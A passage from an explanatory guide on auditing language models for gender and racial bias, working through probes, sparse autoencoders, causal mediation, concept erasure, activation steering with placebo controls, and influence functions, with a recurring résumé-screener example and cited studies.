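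A probe that appears to detect a user's group may be detecting the topic of conversation, which is harder to rule out when the topic is what suggests the group. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, trained probes on introductions in which users either stated their age, gender, race or social class or gave no such information. The probes reached 100% accuracy in cross-validation. They then applied the probes to conversations in which users stated nothing about themselves but mentioned foods, drinks, hobbies or traits associated with a group, such as miso soup. For Gemma 2 9B, the probe predicted "Asian" in 98.8% of conversations with stereotypically Asian content, compared with 7.4% of neutral ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 24.6% and zero.

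Neplenbroek and colleagues conclude that the models inferred the users' race. But the probe's direction may cover Asian food as well as Asian people. When asked to write about the user at a festival "from my culture", Llama described Korean street food and K-pop, which could reflect an assumption about the user or the subject of the conversation. When users asked directly what their race was, the models named the stereotyped group at most 2% of the time.

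Writing style can mislead in the same way, especially if a language model wrote the test résumés. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) examined German résumés that models generated for women and men. Gender was still easy to recover after names and gendered wording were removed, partly because the neutral word *Fachkraft* ("specialist") was consistently more typical of the women's résumés. A probe trained on such texts might detect the generator's stylistic patterns and fail on résumés written by real applicants.

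It therefore helps to train a probe without one kind of signal and then test it on that kind. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) does this with eight types of scenario, training each probe on seven and testing it on the eighth. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compares names, dialect, earlier conversations and explicit labels, which an auditor could use in the same way. If a gender probe trained only on names and pronouns also works on mentions of clubs, that is much better evidence of a general representation of gender than success on more names.

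### Sparse autoencoders

A probe needs labels, so it can find only an attribute that the auditor has already named. A *sparse autoencoder* needs none. It is a separate network that rewrites each internal state as a long list of *features*, nearly all of them zero, and then tries to rebuild the state from that list:

*z* = ReLU(*W*₁*h* + *b*₁)

*ĥ* = *W*₂*z* + *b*₂

The first line is the *encoder*, which turns the state *h* into features *z*; ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The second line is the *decoder*, which produces the reconstruction *ĥ*. Training minimises

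loss = Σ(*hᵢ* − *ĥᵢ*)² + *λ* Σ|*zⱼ*|

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, the second penalises large or numerous features, and *λ* sets the balance between them. Some versions drop the second term and keep only a fixed number of the largest features.

Suppose Khan's state is (2.2, 1.6) and the decoder has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1). Feature values of 1, 2 and 0 rebuild the state exactly, and so do values of 2.2, 0 and 1.6. The first set adds up to 3 and the second to 3.8, so the first has the smaller penalty. If the first feature is active mainly on résumés that mention women's organisations and the second on those that mention accounting, the auditor has a readable description of the state.

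The features come without names, and *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way of labelling them. A language model receives some texts that strongly activate a feature and some that do not, and proposes what the first group has in common. To check the label, a model marks which texts in another set contain that concept, and the tester compares these marks with the feature's actual activity. The test set needs plenty of texts that activate the feature and plenty that do not. If only 5 in 100 activate it, a model that marks none of them will be right 95% of the time.

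### Features that do not match concepts

Even a label that passes this check may be too broad, too narrow or one of several that fit. In *GPT and Prejudice*, Mahran and Simbeck (2025) trained a small language model on 37 novels by ten women, mostly from the nineteenth century, and applied sparse autoencoders to all eight layers. They tested the features on 665 short prompts marked for 11 concepts, including gender, family, marriage and class. They measured how well each feature detected a concept by its *average precision*, which is 1 if every prompt with the concept activates the feature more than every prompt without it. The layer averages were only 0.22 to 0.27, although a few features scored above 0.55.

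Many features also responded to a second concept. In the last two layers, the second concept's score was on average only about a fifth lower than the first's. Part of this overlap comes from the prompts, since "His wife" counts as male, female and marriage at once. The novels may also have linked these concepts so closely that separating them would have done little to improve the model's predictions.

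Conversely, one concept can split into several features. According to *A is for Absorption* (2024), this happens more often in sparser autoencoders, and a larger autoencoder may divide what a smaller one keeps together. In a related failure called *absorption*, a general feature is inactive in some cases where it should apply, and a more specific feature is active instead. For example, a feature for women's organisations might be active for colleges and professional networks but not for chess clubs, which activate a separate chess feature. An auditor who checked only the general feature would wrongly conclude that the model had missed the significance of Khan's club.

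Group information can also be spread across so many features that none stands out. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) found racial differences in the internal states of a model assessing mortgage applications, but could not trace them to particular sparse features.

Peng and colleagues accept that sparse autoencoders are often the wrong tool for a known concept. In an evaluation they cite, with 113 classification tasks, classifiers that used sparse features did no better than those that used the original states. This is unsurprising because the reconstruction loses some information. They argue that the method's strength is listing concepts that nobody specified in advance, and suggest using it in fairness audits. Their evidence comes from other tasks, such as finding what predicts readers' engagement with headlines.

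A clear label also doesn't guarantee that a feature has much influence. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared 90 sparse autoencoders and found only a weak correlation (Kendall's τ = 0.30) between how well labels described the features and how well the features worked for steering.

### Cues for race and ethnicity in three models

Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, combined probes with an analysis of single *neurons*, the units inside a layer. They studied instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on two datasets. The first, ToxiGen, contains machine-generated statements about minority groups, and they used the ones about Asian, Black, Latino and Native American people. The second, C-REACT, contains sentences from real clinical notes about White, Black and Asian patients. Some state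 the patient's race directly, while others give an indirect cue such as a language or country of origin.

In the first of three stages, Hu and colleagues trained probes on the final layer's states, averaged over all tokens in a text. On ToxiGen, the probes identified the group with 75% to 78% accuracy. On C-REACT, they trained separate probes for direct and indirect cues. Accuracy was higher for direct cues, but most of that advantage disappeared on a measure that gives each racial group equal weight.

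Next, Hu and colleagues looked for neurons that push the state in the same direction as the probe's weights for a group. Each neuron adds a fixed list of numbers to the state, multiplied by its activity. They ranked the neurons in the last four layers by the cosine between this list and the probe's weights, and took the top 20. To interpret each neuron, they calculated which next tokens its list would make more likely, and they kept only the neurons whose tokens clearly matched the group.

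The retained neurons covered different aspects of race and ethnicity. Some matched group names, and others matched countries, languages or surnames, such as "Huang" and "Wang" in Llama. Neurons for Native Americans in all three models matched colonial vocabulary, and some neurons for Black people matched racial slurs or words about slavery. Direct cues led mainly to group names and indirect cues to places, such as Haiti and Nigeria for Black patients. For White patients, the indirect probes pointed to Russia because Russian was the most common language among those patients in the data, so such a probe might not recognise a White patient from France.

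The full lists of tokens show how uncertain these interpretations are. The list for one of Llama's Native American neurons includes "colonial" but also "Colonel" and "Colin", so the neuron may respond partly to spelling. The list for another includes both "native" and "energy". Qwen's ToxiGen probe for Black people points mostly to fragments of computer code and unrelated words. Selecting the neurons by hand also made them look tidier than they otherwise would have. When Hu and colleagues measured activity on ToxiGen, the Latino neurons in Llama and Qwen responded clearly to texts about Latinos, but the Asian and Native American neurons were much less consistent.

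In the last stage, Hu and colleagues tested whether the neurons affected an answer. They gave the models clinical sentences with indirect cues and asked whether the patient was White, Black or Asian. They then made the activity of the neurons linked to each model's most common mistake strongly negative, so that each neuron subtracted its list instead of adding it. The last column shows how often changing the direct-cue neurons at the lowest of three strengths corrected that mistake.

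| Model | Probe accuracy, direct cues | Probe accuracy, indirect cues | Most common mistake | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 90% | 82% | White patient classified as Asian (27 of 36 errors) | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 91% | 76% | White patient classified as Black (16 of 21) | 75% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94% | 80% | White patient classified as Asian (395 of 413) | About 80% |

Changing the direct-cue neurons eliminated the original wrong answer in all three models, while changing the indirect-cue neurons left some of the mistakes. Stronger changes caused other errors. At the highest strength, 63% of Qwen's responses were invalid, and Mistral increasingly chose "Asian" instead of "White". How active the neurons were did not reliably predict their influence. Llama's indirect-cue neurons for Asian patients were more active than its direct-cue ones but had less effect.

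The corrections show that these neurons help produce the answer, but not that they caused the model to misjudge the patient. All the mistakes in the table involved White patients, so preventing the model from writing "Asian" would have corrected many of them, but it would also have made correct answers about Asian patients wrong. The figures for Qwen and Mistral are based on only 27 and 16 mistakes. The task asked for the patient's race, so the models had to use racial information. Hu and colleagues did not test whether the same neurons affect a diagnosis or a choice of treatment, where using racial information might be wrong.

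### Finding proxies to test

When an auditor does not know which proxy to test, these methods are most useful for producing a list of candidates. The auditor can train a gender probe on names and pronouns, remove both from a new set of résumés, and see which résumés the probe still classifies confidently. Deleting one section at a time then shows where the information is. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) did something similar by asking language models to guess gender from anonymised résumés. With only languages listed, the models' F1 score was 0.47, about chance level. It rose to 0.77 with activities, 0.86 with volunteering and 0.98 with hobbies. An auditor of the accounting screener would have good reason to start with those three sections.

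The auditor can use sparse features to find possible proxies without a gender probe. They could look for features that are more active in one group's résumés and in rejected résumés, then read the texts that activate those features most. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) similarly links differences in outputs to sparse features, then intervenes on those features. With 16,000 features and a significance threshold of 0.05, about 800 would seem related to rejection by chance, so the auditor should pick candidates using half of the résumés and check them on the other half.

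Suppose a feature labelled "community activities" passes both checks. The texts that activate it mention choirs, netball and parent-teacher associations, and it is active in 30% of women's résumés and 5% of men's. The auditor can run a paired-input test on those activities. If no decisions change, the feature may still reflect some other detail that tends to appear in the same résumés.

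## Altering internal states to test whether group information affects decisions

An auditor who has the model's weights can alter an internal state and run the rest of the model from there. This can show whether gender information that a probe has found in the state affects the decision. In the earlier two-number example, a probe can read Aisha Khan's gender from the first number in her state, but she still gets the interview when the auditor changes that number. She loses the interview when the auditor changes the second number from 3 to 1.

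Probes and interventions can point to different parts of a model. *LEACE* (2023), which introduced a method for erasing information from internal states, removed information about parts of speech from BERT, an older language model, one layer at a time. The model's predictions worsened most after erasure at layer 11, although probes read parts of speech best from earlier layers.

### Tracing an effect through one component

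*Causal mediation analysis* separates the routes by which a cause produces an effect. A drug may act on a disease directly, but it may also cause headaches that lead patients to take aspirin, which has its own effect. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied this idea to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, treating a neuron or an attention head as the intermediate step, like the aspirin in the drug example.

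In their example, a model continues the sentence "The nurse said that" with "he" 3.1% of the time and "she" 22.4% of the time, a ratio *y* of 0.14. After "The man said that", the ratio is 31.5/2.4, or 13.1. Three formulas describe the change:

total effect = *y*(new text) / *y*(old text) − 1

direct effect = *y*(new text, component kept at its old value) / *y*(old text) − 1

indirect effect = *y*(old text, component set to its new value) / *y*(old text) − 1

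The total effect here is 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93. The indirect effect is the part that passes through the chosen component.

The split between direct and indirect effects is easier to see in the additive version of the accounting screener, where the auditor can use differences instead of ratios. Khan's total is −0.4, and removing the women's chess club raises it by 0.8. Suppose one attention head carries 0.6 of that penalty. If the auditor leaves her résumé alone but gives the head the value it would have had without the club, her total rises to +0.2 and she gets an interview. If the auditor removes the club but keeps the head at its old value, her total rises only to −0.2. The indirect effect of 0.6 and the direct effect of 0.2 add up to the full 0.8 because the head has the same influence whichever text the model reads, which need not be true of a real model.

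Vig and colleagues mainly studied versions of GPT-2, an early language model. In the smallest standard version, changing 10 of the 144 attention heads had as much effect on WinoBias sentences as changing all of them. For sentences about occupations, changing about 4% of neurons was enough to match the effect of changing all of them. But the neurons' separate effects added up to only 4.0, while changing them all together had an effect of 112.3, so an auditor who tested neurons one by one would have missed most of this effect.

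Vig and colleagues interpret this as neurons reinforcing one another, and say that their findings hold with other measures. Part of the difference probably comes from using a ratio. If ten neurons each multiply the ratio by 1.5, each has an effect of 0.5, and these add up to 5. Together, the neurons multiply the ratio by about 58, an effect of 57, without any special interaction.

The total effect also measures more than bias. A model with no stereotype about nurses would have a ratio of 1 for "nurse", but it should still prefer "he" after "man". With the same ratio of 13.1 for "man", its total effect would be 12.1. Some of the neurons this test finds may therefore encode the ordinary knowledge that a man is usually referred to as "he".

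### Removing a direction

Another way to test whether a model uses gender is to remove the information. *Null It Out* (2020) proposed *iterative nullspace projection*, which trains a linear classifier to detect the attribute and then deletes the direction that the classifier uses:

*h*′ = *h* − (*w* · *h*)*w* / (*w* · *w*)

Here *h* is the internal state and *w* holds the classifier's weights. One deletion is rarely enough because a new classifier can often find the attribute along another direction. The method therefore repeats the two steps until no classifier does better than chance.

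Each round also deletes any other information that lies along the same direction. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that deleting just the direction between the group averages hid gender about as well as 35 rounds of the older method, and changed the similarities between other words less.

*LEACE* then proved exactly what is necessary. No linear classifier can do better than a constant guess if, and only if, every group has the same average state. The method makes the averages equal while changing the states as little as possible:

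*h*′ = *h* − *W*⁺*PW*(*h* − *m*)

where *m* is the average state. *W* rescales the states so that they vary equally in every direction, *P* picks out the directions that correlate with the group, and *W*⁺ undoes the rescaling.

*LEACE* removed gender from BERT's representations of the biographies in *Bias in Bios* and measured the typical gap between women's and men's true positive rates across occupations. The gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. But refitting the occupation classifier to the altered representations raised the gap to 0.158, undoing about two thirds of the improvement.

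*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li et al., 2026) explains how an attribute can survive this kind of erasure. Suppose 50% of group A and 25% of group B are qualified, as in the firm's first 1,000 applications, and one number in the state is 1 for qualified applicants and 0 for the rest. The number averages 0.50 in group A and 0.25 in group B. An eraser can keep the number and make the averages equal by adding 0.25 to it for everyone in group B. Qualified applicants now have 1 in group A and 1.25 in group B, so anyone who knows that an applicant is qualified can read the group from the state.

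He and colleagues prove that this conflict arises whenever the attribute and the task are associated. An eraser that ignores the task must either lose the linear information needed for the task or leave the attribute detectable among people with the same task label. Their experiments used images of faces and chest X-rays, but the proof also applies to text representations. They propose equalising the groups' averages separately for each task label, which in the screener's case is qualified or unqualified.

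Later tests of the older method, iterative projection, on language models were discouraging. In *BIASEDIT*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025) applied it to four models and measured their preference for gender stereotypes on StereoSet, where 50% means no overall preference. Mistral-7B's score fell only slightly, from 70.2% to 69.2%, and Llama 3 8B's fell from 72.3% to 68.2%. Gemma 2B's fell from 69.3% to 52.2%, but its language modelling score also dropped by 12.5 points.

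Erasing a concept can make it look more important than it is if the erasure also damages other information in the model. When *LEACE* removed part-of-speech information from every layer of LLaMA 7B, the model's prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. A cruder eraser raised it to 3.24, while removing equally many random directions left it at 0.69. The extra error from the cruder eraser was collateral damage, but someone using only that eraser would have counted it as evidence that the model relied on parts of speech.

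### Moving each state to the midpoint

Karvonen and Marks designed an edit for the hiring prompts where written warnings against bias had failed. They took the race and gender directions from a separate set of synthetic scenarios, then tested the edit on real résumés. At each layer, the edit works as follows.

1. Average the states for each group over all tokens. Suppose a state has two numbers and the averages are (4, 3) for women and (2, −1) for men.
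2. Subtract one average from the other, which gives (2, 4).
3. Divide each number by its standard deviation, so that a number that always varies widely does not dominate. With standard deviations of 1.5 and 4, the result is (1.33, 1).
4. Shrink or stretch the result to length 1, which gives the direction *u* = (0.8, 0.6).
5. Project both averages onto *u*. The women's average is at 0.8 × 4 + 0.6 × 3 = 5 and the men's at 0.8 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 1, so the midpoint *b* is 3.
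6. Whenever the model runs, move every state to the midpoint: *h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *u* − *b*)*u*.

If Khan's state is (5, 1), its projection is 4.6. The edit subtracts 1.6*u*, leaving (3.72, 0.04), which has a projection of 3. A man's state with a projection of 0.7 also moves to 3. Deleting the direction would set both projections to 0, which in this example is below both groups' averages. In early trials, this simpler deletion worked for Gemma 2 27B and Mistral Small 24B but left Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

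The midpoint edit reduced the gaps in interview rates from as much as 11 or 12 points to less than 2.5 points in all conditions and less than 1 point in most. It also reduced the gap between candidates from Black and White colleges, even though the race direction came from names. This suggests that the direction probably represents more than first names.

The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general ability across many subjects, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B, 0.5 for Gemma 2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma 3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma 3 12B. In the simple hiring setting, where there was little bias to remove, average acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8 points, so the edit did not just make the models accept or reject everyone. Neither measurement tests whether the edited models still chose the best accountants. That would require résumés with trustworthy labels of applicant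 quality.

The edit leaves some information about a group in place. In the example, it moves the women's average to (2.4, 1.8) and the men's to (3.6, 0.2). Both project to 3 on *u*, but the points differ, so a new linear classifier could tell the groups apart. Dividing by the standard deviations causes this because it turns *u* away from the line between the averages. The formula also subtracts the race and gender corrections separately, so if the two directions overlap, each correction slightly disturbs the other. The edit reduced the gaps despite these flaws, but an auditor should not assume that it removed the group information from the model.

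### A feature for race, cocaine and incarceration

Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, ran hospital discharge summaries through two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and looked for the individual sparse autoencoder features that best predicted whether a patient was Black or White. Only 4.3% of the summaries mentioned race.

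In both models, the best predictor was a feature that responded to terms such as "African-American". It also responded to some conditions more common among Black patients, and to cocaine use. In the smaller model, the texts that activated it most included mentions of incarceration, gunshot wounds and a fight with the police. The feature's published label would not have revealed these associations. Ahsan and Wallace found that general-purpose labels could be badly wrong for medical text. For example, a feature labelled as vehicle maintenance and repairs responded to heart valve replacements in hospital notes.

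They then strengthened the feature while the models read 500 accounts of hospital stays and judged whether each patient might become belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Strengthening a feature for White patients changed the share by −1 point in the smaller model and 9 in the larger one. The models had to state the patient's race first, and with the original feature strengthened, they usually wrote that the patient was Black. None of the reasons they gave for the risk contained a race-related term.

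This is good evidence that the feature can affect the answer and that the stated reasons left it out, but weaker evidence that race was responsible. If one feature represents Black identity, cocaine and prison together, strengthening it may directly suggest a violent history, as adding an arrest to the notes would. The size of the effect is also a poor guide to ordinary use, because Ahsan and Wallace chose how much to strengthen the feature by looking for many "yes" answers and fluent text on 100 other accounts. A paired-input test that adds only the patient's race to the notes avoids both problems.

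They used such pairs to test whether removing race features would reduce bias, but first they tried an easier task, in which the models invented patients with a given condition. Removing the main feature lowered the share of Black patients in the smaller model's stories about cocaine abuse from 88% to 46%, compared with 64% when the prompt warned against stereotypes.

The harder tasks were judging a patient's risk of a condition from real notes and deciding whether to offer pain medication. Stating that a patient was Black instead of White changed the difference between the models' scores for "yes" and "no" by 0.15 to 0.51. Removing seven or nine race features made no difference to this effect in three of the five tests. In the other two, it reduced the effect by 0.05 (from 0.51) and 0.03 (from 0.18). Telling the models not to make assumptions based on race worked better in four of the five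 tests, but it overcorrected for cocaine abuse.

### Equal mortgage decisions and a vector that reverses them

Unlike Ahsan and Wallace, who started from models whose answers depended on race, Tripathy and Buckmann studied a model whose decisions did not. They gave Gemma 3 12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the applicant's name. It approved 27.27% of applications with White-sounding names and 27.13% with Black-sounding names. The decision differed in only 22 pairs, 12 in one direction and 10 in the other.

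Inside the model, the two groups' states still differed. Tripathy and Buckmann subtracted the average state for the White group from the average for the Black group at the last token of the prompt, where the model makes its decision. The length of this difference grew from nearly 0 in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then shrank to about 8 in the last. At the two layers where they compared its size with that of the states, it was only about 1% as large.

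They used the mean difference *μ* for steering:

*h*′ = *h* + *αμ*

where *α* is the strength. In a sample of 100 pairs, the model had approved 32 applications with White-sounding names. Adding *μ* at a strength of 40 in layers 18 to 24 turned nearly all of these approvals into denials. The same kind of steering in early or late layers had little effect. When they took the vector from layer 46 and added it at layer 24, all 32 decisions flipped at a strength of 10.

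| | Ahsan and Wallace | Tripathy and Buckmann |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Gemma 2, 2B and 9B | Mainly Gemma 3 12B |
| Effect of changing race in the text | Small but significant differences in answer scores | No detectable difference in approvals |
| What they strengthened | One sparse feature | The difference between group averages |
| Effect of strengthening it | 51 to 80 points more predictions of belligerence | Nearly all of 32 approvals reversed |
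| Sparse race feature | Found in both models | Not found |

Several differences between the studies could explain why only one found a sparse race feature. Ahsan and Wallace took each feature's highest activity anywhere in a long text, so a feature that responded to a single phrase would count. In Tripathy and Buckmann's applications, only the name signalled race, and much of their analysis concerned the last token, where a feature tied to the name might no longer be active. They suggest that race may be spread over many features, or that their autoencoders, with about 16,000 features, were too small. Not finding a race feature is therefore poor evidence that the model has no information about race.

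### How far the steering moved the states

Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that fair decisions can hide an internal bias that could change them. Whether that follows depends on how strongly they had to steer the model's state. Changing a White-sounding name to a Black-sounding one moves the state by *μ* on average, which is equivalent to a steering strength of 1. That change had already been tested with the paired applications, and the approval rates were practically the same. The lowest steering strength used was 5, and it took a strength of 40 to flip nearly all decisions. At that strength, the added vector was about 40% as large as the state.

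The mean difference grows through the layers, so the layer-46 vector may not be more powerful even though it needed a strength of only 10. Ten times a late vector may be a larger change than forty times an earlier one. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) makes a similar point about comparing models, since the same strength can produce changes of very different sizes.

In the midpoint example, the group averages project to 5 and 1, a difference of 4. Steering a man's state from 1 at a strength of 40 moves it by 160, to 161. The auditor can check whether ordinary résumés ever produce such a value by projecting the states from several thousand of them. If all the projections lie between −3 and 9, no applicant would put the model in the steered state, and its behaviour there is weak evidence of how it treats applicants.

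If some résumés do reach 161, gender alone is unlikely to be the reason. The direction may also track something like years of experience or résumé length, which steering would change as well. More troubling, a clearer signal of gender than a name, such as an explicit statement, might move the state much further. The auditor can test this by adding such a statement to the text.

A state can also be unnatural without being extreme on any single measure. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that many common interventions push states outside their natural range. This is sometimes harmless, but it can also activate parts of the network that play no role on ordinary inputs, making the result seem to confirm a mechanism the model does not normally use.

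The asymmetry in the mortgage results is another reason for caution. In Gemma 3, pushing towards the Black average caused denials, but pushing towards the White average rarely caused approvals. In Qwen2.5 14B, steering worked best on applications with Black-sounding names, which it moved towards the White average. Tripathy and Buckmann treat the asymmetry as a hidden directional bias. But Gemma 3 denied most applications before steering, and a disturbance that makes denial more likely would reverse approvals and leave denials unchanged. The fairest check is to take approved applications with White-sounding and Black-sounding names, push each set towards the other group's average, and compare the results. The paper's account of that comparison is unclear because it describes both sets of Black-named applications as denials.

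Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, make a more specific case that a model can give fair answers and still have a hidden bias. They found a direction in the model's internal states that represents its estimate of a user's competence, and showed that steering along it changed answers in a hiring task. Gender, race and social class shifted this estimate even where the model's answers showed no gap. Together, these results link personal details to a relevant judgement, and that judgement to a decision. The size of the shift that occurs without steering still matters, because a small one would change decisions only for borderline applicants.

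### Placebo directions

A large push in any direction may change a decision, so researchers compare steering with placebos. Tripathy and Buckmann built placebo vectors from pairs of names from the same racial group. These reversed far fewer approvals than the racial vector, but they were also much shorter, and the paper mentions no rescaling. If the racial vector had a length of 12 and the placebo a length of 3, a placebo at strength 40 would push only as hard as the racial vector at strength 10. A fair comparison would rescale the placebo to the racial vector's length.

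*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) uses three stricter placebos. The first has the same length as the real vector, the second comes from the same examples with their labels shuffled, and the third disturbs the model's answers to unrelated prompts as much as the real vector does. The real vectors changed the intended behaviour by 0.124 on average, while all three placebos had effects near zero.

Comparing a vector only with random directions can be too weak a test. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compared a vector for one task with vectors of equal length for other tasks. In a Llama model, the matching vector had an effect of 0.82 and the others had at most 0.09. In a Qwen model, the matching vector had an effect of 0.54, but three of the others had effects of 0.61 to 0.67. A random vector had an effect of only 0.18, so someone who used it as the only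 placebo would have wrongly concluded that the effect was specific to the task. Directions for age, region or writing style would be better placebos for a gender direction.

A random direction can also affect the outcome. In an experiment on story writing, *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) found that one random direction lowered the measured outcome by 6.6 percentage points at a strength of 16 and by 7.8 points at 32. It is safer to use many placebo directions and report the full range of their effects.

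### Side effects

Steering can also damage a model's language. *It's How You Ask* (2026) steered a model along the difference between prompts written in styles associated with women and with men. Small shifts towards the style associated with women made the model's answers more hesitant, and large shifts made them incoherent.

This damage is easy to overlook when the test allows only two answers. Suppose a steered screener gives "reject" a probability of 0.20, "interview" 0.15 and meaningless tokens 0.65. Software that accepts only the two valid answers will record a rejection, although the model is no longer making a sensible decision. Tripathy and Buckmann checked for this in Llama 3.1 8B and found that the two permitted answers had a combined probability below 0.5 at the layers where steering worked, so they did not count the changed decisions as reliable. An auditor should report this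 combined probability for every steering strength, along with the model's performance on an unrelated task.

### Backup pathways

Removing information from one place may have no effect because the model has another copy. Suppose two attention heads both detect the women's chess club, and either one is enough for the screener to deduct a point. Removing the club from the résumé removes the deduction, so the total effect is one point. If the auditor leaves the club in the text and changes only one head, the other head still triggers the deduction, so the indirect effect is 0. If the auditor removes the club from the text but keeps that first head at its old value, that head still triggers the deduction, so the direct effect is also 0.

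Copies can also exist at different tokens and layers. If the auditor erases gender from the last token, a later layer may copy it back from the token for Khan's first name. Karvonen and Marks edited every token at every layer, which leaves fewer places for a copy. Ahsan and Wallace tried removing race features from five consecutive layers instead of one, but this worked no better. They suggest that race may be mixed with medical concepts in realistic cases, so removing it could also remove information the model needs.

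Changing the states at one layer changes them at all later layers. To erase information at every layer, *LEACE* therefore starts at the first and fits each eraser to states that the earlier erasers have already altered. Information that no linear classifier can detect may still survive, and the model's later layers might use it because they are not linear.

For these reasons, an edit that changes decisions is more informative than one that does not. Suppose the auditor returns to the 1,000 pairs of résumés in which 40 decisions flipped against the women's chess club and 20 in its favour. A midpoint edit for gender reduces these counts to 11 and 10, so the gap falls from 2 points to 0.1. Equally large edits along placebo directions give average counts of 39 and 21, a gap of 1.8 points. If the screener also ranks qualified accountants as well as before, the auditor has good evidence that it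 used the information along the gender direction. If the gender edit had left the counts at 40 and 20, the screener could still have been using gender through another route, and the paired résumés would still show that the club affected its decisions.

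## Tracing biased behaviour to training data and training stages

Altering a model's internal states can show that its decisions use gender information, but not where the model learned to use it. To show that a training source caused a bias, someone has to change the source, retrain the model and compare the results.

Suppose the firm fine-tuned its screener on 10,000 past decisions, and the auditor suspects that the 2,000 from one branch office led it to penalise women's clubs. Training results vary by chance, for instance with the order of the examples, so the auditor trains five copies on each version of the data. With all the decisions included, the gaps against the women's chess club range from 1.6 to 2.4 points and average 2.0. The average falls to 0.8 without the branch's decisions, but only to 1.9 without 2,000 random decisions from other offices. Having less data therefore explains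 little of the drop, and removing this branch's decisions in particular lowers the gap by about 1.1 points.

If two branches had taught the same penalty, removing only one might have changed nothing, as with redundant clues in a résumé. The experiment also tests only removal. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that removing a document, changing its weight and replacing a whole mixture of sources are different interventions, so an estimate of one's effect doesn't hold for the others.

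In their work on sentences beginning "We are", Hu and colleagues fine-tuned models on tweets by US partisans, and the models took on the biases in the tweets. This shows that such text can produce a bias, but not that it produced the biases the models already had.

Repeating the pretraining of a large model is far too expensive for an audit, so researchers use cheaper substitutes.

| Method | What it measures | What it assumes |
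|---|---|---|
| Corpus counts | How often words for a group appear near words for a job or an insult | The counts capture what the model learned |
| Influence functions | How the output would change if one example counted slightly more or less | Training has settled, and small changes predict large ones |
| Trajectory methods | The effect of leaving an example out of one training update | The formula matches the way the model was trained |
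| Similarity | How closely a training example resembles the output | Similar examples are influential ones |
| Stage comparison | Bias before and after each stage of training | The test works equally well on both versions |

### Counting words in the training text

An auditor could count how often each occupation, such as "accountant", appears with "he" and with "she" in a training corpus, then check whether the occupations with the most uneven counts also have the largest gender gaps in the model's behaviour. A correlation would not show that the counts caused the gaps. For example, biographies of female surgeons may be rarer than those of male surgeons and also describe different work, and the model could be learning from the descriptions.

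Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, found a strong correlation of this kind and then tested it by changing the counts. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, an older language model, to predict occupations from the biographies in *Bias in Bios*, with the pronouns removed. A 10% increase in the share of an occupation's biographies about women was associated with a 6.5% increase in the ratio of women's to men's true positive rates.

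They then discarded biographies until each occupation had as many women as men. If the gender imbalance had caused the gaps, this should have reduced them. But the gaps stayed fairly stable, and their pattern across occupations correlated at 0.94 with the original pattern. Discarding biographies changes the number for each gender but not the content of those that remain.

Counting terms in the wrong corpus can also miss the source of a bias. In a second task, Steed and colleagues trained classifiers to detect toxic comments and measured how often they wrongly flagged harmless ones that mentioned groups such as gay or Jewish people. When they deleted every comment with such a term from the fine-tuning data, the pattern of errors still correlated with the original at 0.93. For a model without pretraining, the correlation after the same deletion was 0.09. They suspect that the pretrained model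 had already learned from the web that words such as "gay" often appear as insults. A count of these words in the remaining fine-tuning data would have been zero and would not have explained the bias.

### Influence functions

An *influence function* estimates how a model's behaviour would change if one training example counted for slightly more. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, give the formula as

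influence of *z* = −∇*φ*(*θ*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, *θ*)

Here *z* is the training example, *θ* is the model's weights, *φ* is the behaviour of interest and *L* is the loss, which measures the model's error on an example. The symbol ∇ stands for a gradient, this time with respect to the weights. *H*, the *Hessian*, describes how the gradient of the average loss changes as the weights change.

For example, a model with a single parameter *θ* learns to predict one number from the examples 40, 50, 60 and 90. It minimises the average of ½(*θ* − *z*)² over the examples *z*, so it settles on their mean, 60. The gradient of the loss for the example 90 is 60 − 90 = −30, and *H* is 1. The behaviour of interest is the prediction itself, so its gradient is also 1. The influence of 90 is therefore −1 × 1 × (−30) = 30. Giving that example a small extra weight *ε* raises the prediction by about 30*ε*.

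Each example starts with a quarter of the total weight, so the estimated change from removing 90 is 30 × (−1/4) = −7.5. The true change is −10, because the mean of 40, 50 and 60 is 50. The estimate is too small because it uses the initial rate of change throughout, while the actual rate increases as the weight of 90 shrinks and each remaining example counts for more.

With thousands of examples, this error would be tiny for any one of them, but a bias probably comes from many examples together. Removing both 60 and 90 lowers the mean to 45, a change of −15. The influence estimates for the two, 0 and −7.5, add up to −7.5, and even their true separate effects, 0 and −10, add up to −10. An auditor who adds the influence scores of 2,000 branch decisions can make the same mistake on a larger scale.

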